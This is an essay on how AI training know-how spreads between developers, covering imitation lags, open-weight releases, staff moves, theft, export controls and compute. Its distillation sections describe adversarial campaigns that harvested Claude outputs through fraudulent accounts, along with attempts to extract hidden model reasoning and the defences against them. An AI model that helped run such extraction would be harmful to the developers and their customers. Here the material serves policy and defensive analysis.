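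The starting point makes an even bigger difference for OpenAI. Pachocki dates the first results that made the team confident to mid-2023. *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety group Redwood Research, dates the project to November 2023 at the latest, when outsiders first heard the name Q*.

| Clock starts | Time until DeepSeek released R1 |
|---|---|
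| OpenAI gets its first convincing results, mid-2023 | About 18 months |
| Outsiders hear of Q*, November 2023 | About 14 months |
| OpenAI announces o1, September 2024 | 4 months |

OpenAI told no one outside the company about its result for about three-quarters of the 18-month lag. The secret seems to have held even though several other companies had the skill to follow it up. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about training on chains of thought. The four months after o1's release matter most for sales, since OpenAI couldn't earn anything from o1 before then, but the full 18 months are the better figure for research, because OpenAI could build on the result the whole time.

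DeepSeek was one of several laboratories that released reasoning models within months of o1, according to Epoch AI. The web pages in DeepSeek's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have benefited from OpenAI's outputs as well as from its hints.

### AlphaFold 2 and its imitators

AlphaFold 2 is an older case with a similar lag. In November 2020, this DeepMind system predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far more accurately than any competitor in CASP14, a blind contest. DeepMind outlined the approach but did not publish the full method until July 2021. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team got close to AlphaFold 2's performance within seven months of its release, despite having little public information.

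That team, led by Minkyung Baek and David Baker at the University of Washington, knew the rough outline of AlphaFold 2 from DeepMind's presentation but had to work out much of the design themselves. They tried a range of network designs and settled on one that handles a protein's sequence, the distances between its parts and its 3D coordinates side by side, passing information between the three. Their network differed from AlphaFold 2 and came close to matching its performance.

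In both cases the imitators were strong research groups that already worked on the problem, so they had the absorptive capacity to use a few hints. They also had a clear target, because anybody can check a mathematics answer and CASP publishes the correct protein structures. A better way of filtering training data gives rivals no such target, and they may not notice that it exists. Both cases are also famous successes, and teams that gave up on copying a result after a year would rarely write about it, so four to seven months is probably near the fast end of the range of imitation lags.

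### What open-weight developers publish

DeepSeek published R1's weights with an account of how it had trained them, and other researchers quickly took up the method. By March 2025, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) had laid out the main steps, and by May, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had surveyed attempts to reproduce R1. But the survey notes that DeepSeek had left out many details needed for a full reproduction, and that researchers still didn't know the best design for the rewards or the learning algorithm.

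DeepSeek later filled some of these gaps in a longer version of its report, which includes test results from April 2025 and gives settings that another team would otherwise have to find by experiment. One is the clip ratio, which limits how far a round of updates can push the model towards or away from an answer. PPO users typically set it near 0.2. DeepSeek used 10 in the first stage of training R1, and warned that a lower value cuts off learning for many tokens while a higher one can make training unstable.

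Open-weight releases usually leave out information about training data, and Buck and Anders observe that developers keep their data mixes secret. The architecture is hard to hide because nobody can run the model without knowing how its parts fit together. Anyone who downloads Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, can see how its trillion parameters are arranged, the kind of detail OpenAI withheld for GPT-4.

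Open-weight developers learn a lot from each other this way. DeepSeek published MLA, a memory-saving version of attention, in 2024. A model normally stores a large block of numbers for every earlier token as it writes, and MLA stores a compressed version instead. Moonshot AI used MLA in Kimi K2 in 2025, and DeepSeek later trained its V4 model with the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot had made work at scale. Neither company had to pay the other. The exchange looks much like the trading of know-how that von Hippel found among steel minimills, except that it happened in public.

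Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders. Epoch AI points out that developers with far more compute can copy MLA and GRPO as easily as smaller ones can, and that big laboratories still follow the academic literature for this reason. Outsiders can't tell how much of it these laboratories use, because they don't publish their training methods. A leader that follows published research closely but publishes little can adopt its followers' discoveries with little effort, while the followers have to reconstruct the leader's methods from hints.

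The spread of methods through released models depends on decisions that companies can reverse. Alibaba offers the most downloaded family of open models but keeps its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed. Meta argued publicly for open models in 2024 but had begun to back away from them by early 2026, although it then spoke of eventually opening versions of its next generation of models. Baidu switched from closed to open models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

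### Staff who change employers

A researcher who changes employers can bring knowledge that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed and why. How often this happens depends partly on the law. Many American employers ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to join a competitor for a certain time after leaving. California's courts won't enforce such promises.

Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston, because engineers in California could take what they knew to a competitor or a start-up. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of this idea in 2006. They found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. The rates were about as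 high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law mattered as well as Silicon Valley's culture. But outside the computer industry, Californians didn't change jobs more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found better evidence of cause and effect in Michigan, which repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform. In a 2009 study, they used patent records to compare Michigan's inventors before and after the change with inventors in states that kept their bans. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers, and the drop was larger for those who had firm-specific skills or worked in narrow technical fields. An engineer who knows one developer's training software in depth seems to fit that description.

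Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, measured what companies gain when they hire AI workers from each other. They searched about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related titles and skills, found about 1.2 million AI workers, and matched these workers' moves to 3,502 American public companies. For each company they calculated an "AI pool", the average share of AI workers at the firms it had hired from, weighted by how many AI workers came from each. For example, a company that hired three AI workers from a firm where AI workers make up 2% of staff, and one from a firm where they make up 0.4%, has an AI pool of 1.6%.

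Companies with twice as large an AI pool sold only an estimated 0.35% or so more with the same capital, materials and labour. The estimated effect for ordinary information technology is four to six times larger, but IT staff make up about ten times as much of the workforce. Relative to the number of workers involved, Wang and colleagues estimate that the AI spillover is two to three times as large as the IT spillover.

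They also found that most of the gain came from hiring from "flat" firms, which have few layers of management, and from firms that experiment a lot. This part is less convincing because their measure of flatness may mostly pick out large employers. They divided the number of employees by the number of management levels, and their method can't count more than 12 levels. A company with 100,000 employees always scores above 8,000, while a 200-person start-up with five levels scores 40.

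Wang and colleagues used differences in non-compete enforcement between states to check whether better companies just hire from more advanced firms. The effect kept its direction but changed in size, and they drew conclusions only about the direction. Most companies in the sample use AI but don't build leading models, so the results are weak evidence of how much a training method spreads when a researcher moves between AI laboratories.

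The pay developers offer suggests they think researchers take a lot of knowledge with them when they change employers. Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025. In the example of a method that saves $2 billion a year, getting the method three months sooner is worth about $500 million, so a researcher who could reliably bring that about would justify such an offer. Trade-secret law forbids the new employer to use the old one's confidential methods, but in practice these are hard to separate from a researcher's general skill. Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that hiring talented people doesn't by itself give a company their knowledge.

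Researchers move in both directions between developers with more compute and those with less, according to Epoch AI, which gives the example of people leaving OpenAI for the French developer Mistral AI. Higher pay draws researchers towards the developers with more compute. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. DeepSeek seems to retain its staff fairly well, at least in the short run. The longer version of the R1 report marks five contributors as having left, none of them among the 18 core contributors.

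### How much insiders know

Staff also talk to people outside their companies. Buck has friends at several AI companies and often hears about one company from people at another, and researchers occasionally mention things that sound like important secrets. Buck and Anders tried to estimate how much more an employee knows than an outsider. Buck would find a typical employee's access to private information at a leading AI company about as useful as seeing now everything that an outsider will know in about 2.5 months.

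The figure is a personal guess, close to the median answer of the company staff Buck asked. There was no proper survey, and Buck would like somebody to run one. The outsider in the comparison is unusually well connected, so the gap would be wider for an ordinary researcher.

The estimate also covers only information that helps make AI safe. Buck and Anders rank algorithms and architectures as the least important inside knowledge for safety, behind how companies train their models to behave well and what unreleased models can do. A rival developer would probably reverse that order, and would care a lot about the data mixes that Buck and Anders dismiss. The 2.5-month estimate could therefore greatly understate how much an insider's knowledge would help a competitor.

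The delay between developing a model and disclosing it has varied. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. More recently, Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model about a month after it began using the model internally. Several developers can also know a method before anyone publishes it. In 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew these rules, so the publication was mainly useful to other developers.

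A single employee sees only part of a company's sensitive knowledge, because companies divide it up internally. Buck and Anders think a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. They expect the gap to shrink for now, as competition forces companies to release models sooner. It could grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to keep its best models to itself.

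### Theft and export controls

Staff sometimes take knowledge illegally. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with companies in China. A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The copying began in 2022, nearly two years before the charges, so a developer may not learn of a theft until long after a rival could have used the stolen information.

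In October 2026 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty, so the case is unresolved. Recordings from such a room would probably reveal more about plans and results than about training details.

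Governments can also slow the legal routes. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

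Under these rules MLA, GRPO and DeepSeek's published account of R1 could keep spreading freely because they are already public. If DeepSeek or Moonshot AI finds a new method next year and it is on the list, the company might need a licence before publishing it. How much that slows the spread would depend on whether officials take days or months to grant the licence.

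## Training on a rival's model outputs

Through distillation, a developer can gain part of a stronger model's ability by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. It can do this without hiring anyone or learning any of its rival's methods, whereas buying one of Pilkington's panes brought a glassmaker no closer to making float glass.

### How distillation works

In the original technical sense, distillation means training a small model (the student) to match the probabilities that a large model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't expose enough information for this, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter post from February 2026. Rivals train on the teacher's text instead, in roughly four steps:

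1. The developer collects prompts in areas where its own model is weak, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It throws out the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest, token by token.
4. It goes on with its own training, usually reinforcement learning.

A teacher model can also help less directly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to clean their training data and to grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

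Training on a leader's model outputs gives a rival the results of the leader's training but not the methods that produced them. When the leader releases its next model, the rival has to collect new outputs.

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret must still sell the model's answers to make money from it, and a customer buying answers for training can look much like one buying them for work. The answers also cost little compared with the research behind them. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. Because the seller's chips generate the answers, Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute.

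### How much it saves

In the clearest public example, DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It used 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at about 4 billion tokens. The table gives these models' scores on AIME, MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options each). Size here means the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for any one token.

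| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

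Distillation also made the student model worse at some things. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports its own tests of the distilled 32B model and Alibaba's ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test | Alibaba's chat version | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7 | 70.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 44.6 | 61.8 |
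| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended chat) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

Mathematics scores alone can greatly overstate how much of a gap distillation has closed, because the average gain across many tasks can be tiny. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that training on R1's data raised overall scores by 1.63% for the Qwen family and 2.65% for Meta's Llama family. Logical reasoning improved by 9.5% and 19.9% respectively, while several of the models got worse at understanding text or extracting information from it.

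DeepSeek found that small models improved more through distillation, by training on R1's answers, than through reinforcement learning of their own. *DeepSeek-R1* warns, however, that further progress may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best evidence that distillation can reduce the training tokens needed across many skills. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B with about one-sixth as many training tokens. It scored higher on the 2025 AIME (78.1 against 70.9) and lower on GPQA (57.5 against 67.3). Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because the team also improved its data selection and much else.

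Although the figure is an upper bound, it counts only tokens and leaves out the computing needed to generate the teacher's answers. Training took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, reports that the team spent millions of GPU-hours on synthetic data, which is text written by models for training. The chips differed, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but generating the data may well have taken more computing than the training run. A developer that buys its answers from a rival avoids doing most of this computing itself.

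Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of broad capability several-fold. Distilling R1 saved several times the compute on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a gap that reflects the tests more than distillation itself. Student models may also do well on popular tests and badly elsewhere, especially on tasks that require recalling many facts. If the true saving is threefold, a follower with 10% of the leader's compute would get about as far as one with 30% would without distillation.

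### Accusations and China's defence

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised distillation, done within a company or under a licence that permits it, from adversarial distillation. The dispute between American and Chinese developers is about adversarial distillation.

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Most of the exchanges targeted coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

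Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert put the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion in Olmo 3's comparable dataset. But he expected DeepSeek's small share to make a negligible difference to its next model. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, which rest on request metadata and network addresses. Anthropic also cites the campaigns in support of the chip export controls it favours.

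Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest campaign so far, with some 28.8 million exchanges (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six companies (the four above, StepFun and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI) and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

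The agencies' details are less reliable than their conclusion. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 a month later, so the list and the dates can't both be right. R1 came out in January 2025, before either of those models. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

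*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes more openly documented cases, drawn from a review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other records. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, but the documents contain no instruction to companies to distill American models.

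Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. In August, the Communist Party's magazine *Qiushi* presented distillation as a way to keep AI development open to everyone, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. American developers also use distillation. Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

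### The main cause, or one of several

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. None of the three estimated how much of the progress came from distillation.

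CNAS leans towards Washington's view, mostly because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is also less developed, so Chinese developers may depend more on answers from American models. Both points suggest that distillation is useful, which few people dispute, but not that it matters more than everything else.

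CNAS acknowledges that a direct test of distillation's effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models do best at science and coding, which may be easier to distill, but their makers may also have spent more on these skills because they sell.

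Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, mainly because developers now train their best models with reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes up most of the compute, and another model's answers can't replace them. A teacher can still grade the attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this, but the student's developer has to build and run the training system. Adding a teacher's answers can also make a student worse in ways that are hard to predict, so even distillation takes research skill.

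Reinforcement learning also creates a spillover from leaders to followers that does not depend on distillation. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes how leading American developers pay suppliers very large sums for new training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Followers, often Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount.

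On this evidence, distillation looks like one substantial cause among several. A several-fold saving in compute matters, but Epoch AI doubts it could make up for a tenfold shortage. A company that relied on distillation alone would also have trouble with the training that matters most now.

### Hidden reasoning, account checks and sanctions

Developers' main technical defence is to hide their models' reasoning, because a final answer may be only a few lines long, while the reasoning includes the steps a rival's model could learn from. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning since o1, and Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning but later hid it.

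OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes an internal study of how much protection hiding a model's reasoning gives. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a user would see, including summaries. The copy that saw the reasoning usually did better after the initial round of training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most compute in the test, and it lost to the other copy when it had less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to withhold less than one might expect from a rival that does a lot of its own training.

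OpenAI has become much better at hiding its models' reasoning. In automated tests, attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, these were OpenAI's own attackers, and outside attackers will keep trying new methods.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, using data from real campaigns, that new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has also turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic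 and, since 24 September, has charged for some blocked requests, which can affect honest customers. Anthropic doesn't know how long the measures will keep working, and it can count only the campaigns it detects.

A 90% cut may not be enough, since it would reduce Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens to 15 to 40 billion, several times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure covers reasoning, while Lambert's covers everything. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities and released its own model's weights, others can freely distill from that model. A leader therefore has to stop nearly everyone from distilling its models.

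Contracts have done little so far to prevent distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, but distillation isn't illegal in itself. According to Interconnects, small American developers used to worry about these terms, until it became clear that nobody was enforcing them against firms like theirs.

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft could bring financial sanctions or a place on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. The think tank CNAS recommends blacklisting the foreign intermediaries that pass on access to American models, but warns that this may not cut them off, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat online access to a model as subject to its controls. It therefore also recommends an emergency presidential order letting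 the government bar American companies from serving particular foreign developers. The threat of penalties may already be having some effect. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

The harder test of the defences against distillation is whether they slow followers down. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that hidden reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek and that Chinese developers could fall further behind. But the United States tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. Nobody yet knows how much of any slowdown the defences caused.

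### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained on the outputs of OpenAI's products before it banned distillation from closed models in 2023, according to AI Under Heaven. In the summer of 2026, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI team not to distill any outside model. He said staff should accept some short-term losses and not use other companies' output to climb the rankings, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*.

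The ban seems to have hurt ByteDance. Stan notes that ByteDance is the one major Chinese developer Anthropic hasn't accused, and that several smaller Chinese companies Anthropic did accuse have overtaken it. Some employees see the ban as one reason the company trails, according to UDN's *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」*. This is the nearest thing to a comparison with and without distillation, but it involves a single company, and employees who wanted to distill have a reason to blame the ban.

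Zhang argued, according to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, that distilling Claude only reproduces what Claude can already do, so it can keep narrowing the gap but will hardly ever take a company past the leader. Timing supports this argument because a follower can't start collecting answers until the leader's model is on sale, and then has to train on them. If that takes four months, a follower that only imitates will always be at least four months behind, however well it imitates.

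A student model can surpass its teacher if its developer adds improvements of its own. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Epoch AI thinks a follower has a chance of overtaking the leader only with new methods, but that catching up first makes overtaking easier. Distillation can also free up compute for research into such methods.

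A company that trains on a rival's outputs risks no longer doing its own research. Cohen and Levinthal's warning about firms that stop investing in a fast-moving field would apply, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 made a similar point about depending on other developers' breakthroughs. So far, the companies that Anthropic accused haven't stopped running their own experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek developed MLA and GRPO.

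## Why a known method is worth more to a developer with more compute

Distillation and leaks can give a follower much of what a leader knows, but they don't give it the leader's compute. If every training method became public on the day a developer first used it, the developer with the most compute would probably still have the best model.

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of a better method. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the level that a given budget can reach. A small developer can build what only the leader could build before, but the leader can use the same method with its larger budget to build something better. How much a leak hurts the leader therefore depends on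 how much of its lead comes from methods rather than compute.

### How much of the lead is compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They then fitted the equation

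ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and c is training compute. δ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures progress shared by all developers. ν is specific to each developer, and ε is the residual for each model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising after the score flattens near 100%.

The estimated β is 0.79, so if a model scores 50%, a similar model with ten times the compute should score about 69%. Dividing any other term by β and raising 10 to the result converts that term into a multiple of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods came to 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so matching a late-2024 model in early 2023 would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute.

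By the same conversion, Microsoft and Nvidia got about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, Google about 6 times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which have the most to lose from a leak, were roughly 9 to 13 times, but so imprecise that these companies may have had no advantage at all.

Mertens and colleagues also broke down the rise in the best score over the period, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and the fall in the compute needed to score 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

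| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model (score rose from 30% to 85%) | Smallest model to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 (about 5,000 times more) | −1.4 (about 50 times less) |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than all of the rise at the frontier, while shared progress and developers' own advantages account for nearly all of the rise among small models.

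The study's headline figure, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, is compute's share of a single top model's estimated score (77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5), not its share of the gap between OpenAI and a rival at one moment. Compute explained 32% of the differences in score across all 809 models and 45% across those of the major developers.

The frontier result also depends on the slope β. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 largest models from major developers, β fell to 0.47. At that slope, 5,000 times more compute would add about 1.7 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, and shared progress would be worth about a 50-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one. The sample is small, but these models are the closest to the frontier.

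Companies like OpenAI don't publish their training compute, so the figures for many closed models are outside guesses. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the guesses. DeepSeek V3 then became the top model, and compute was still the largest contributor. However, the parts in their table for this analysis add up to 1.2, while the listed total is 2.5 and the two scores imply a total of about 1.8, so the table contains an error.

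The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models such as o1. With the few available ones added, compute accounted for somewhat less of the progress at the frontier. The main finding comes from a single test, although a mathematics test gave a similar result, with compute's share at about 75%.

The developer advantages may not be secret methods either, because Mertens and colleagues define them to include good datasets and teacher models, and count only the student's training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. In this regression it would look about thirty times as efficient as its teacher. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text that other models wrote, and Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking and distilling a larger model.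 Relying on other models in this way probably explains part of their sixtyfold advantage, and why developer advantages matter most for small models.

Better data may explain another part. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of each year's public model recipe and each year's public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. They used only public data, but if private data matters as much, much of the "secret sauce" is in data recipes, which rivals find hard to see from outside.

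Developers get inconsistent results even from their own methods. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date.

### When copying narrows the gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, according to Epoch AI, while MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) together spent about $360 million over roughly the same period. Epoch AI asks whether followers can make up for this gap of about eleven to one by using compute more efficiently. It concludes that copying helps only if it raises the follower's efficiency more than the leader's.

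Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1. Each developer's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by its gain in efficiency. This is the amount it would have needed to get the same results with the old methods.

| Who gains from a method | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Only the follower, threefold | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
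| Both, threefold | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Leader fourfold, follower twofold | 40 | 2 | 20 |

Distillation is the best candidate for the second row, because the follower trains on a stronger model's answers and the leader has no stronger model to train on. (The threefold saving is in line with Epoch AI's low-confidence guess.) Most other routes look more like the third row. For example, when DeepSeek publishes a way to save memory, OpenAI can use it on ten times as many chips.

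A leader's own secret method works like the second row in reverse. If it doubles the leader's efficiency, the gap is 20 until the follower learns it and 10 afterwards. So a leak removes the advantage the method added, but the leader keeps the lead it gets from compute.

Reasoning models came closest to an exception. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. R1 roughly matched o1 on some tests, so for a few months DeepSeek seemed to have overcome a tenfold gap in compute. But OpenAI had invented the approach and could later apply more compute to the same kind of training.

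Epoch AI also mentions an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. This spillover is large by the standards of innovation economics, but it is hard to translate into compute, and Epoch AI doubts that it would offset a tenfold compute shortage.

### Methods that pay more at larger scale

The last row of the table, where the leader gains more, may describe some of the most important methods in AI. Before the Transformer, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds and compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy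 target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

Most improvements don't become more valuable with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested newer ways of encoding word positions, keeping training stable and adjusting parameters, and found that these helped by about the same factor at every size they tried. The combined gain was less than tenfold. They estimate that efficiency rose 3,360-fold for the largest budgets between 2012 and 2023, and they attribute 88% of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws. A developer training at 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, might have gained only about twentyfold from the same discoveries.

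Those two totals imply that the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If a method doubles a small developer's effective compute and quadruples that of a developer with ten times as much, the gap between them could grow from 10 times to 20. Cohen and Klepper's large firm gained more because it applied the same percentage saving to more output, whereas here the percentage itself grows with size.

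The gap of 20 is in units of the old method's compute. Both developers now use Transformers, and the leader still has ten times as much compute. But that advantage improves a Transformer more than it improves an LSTM, so the performance gap between their models has grown.

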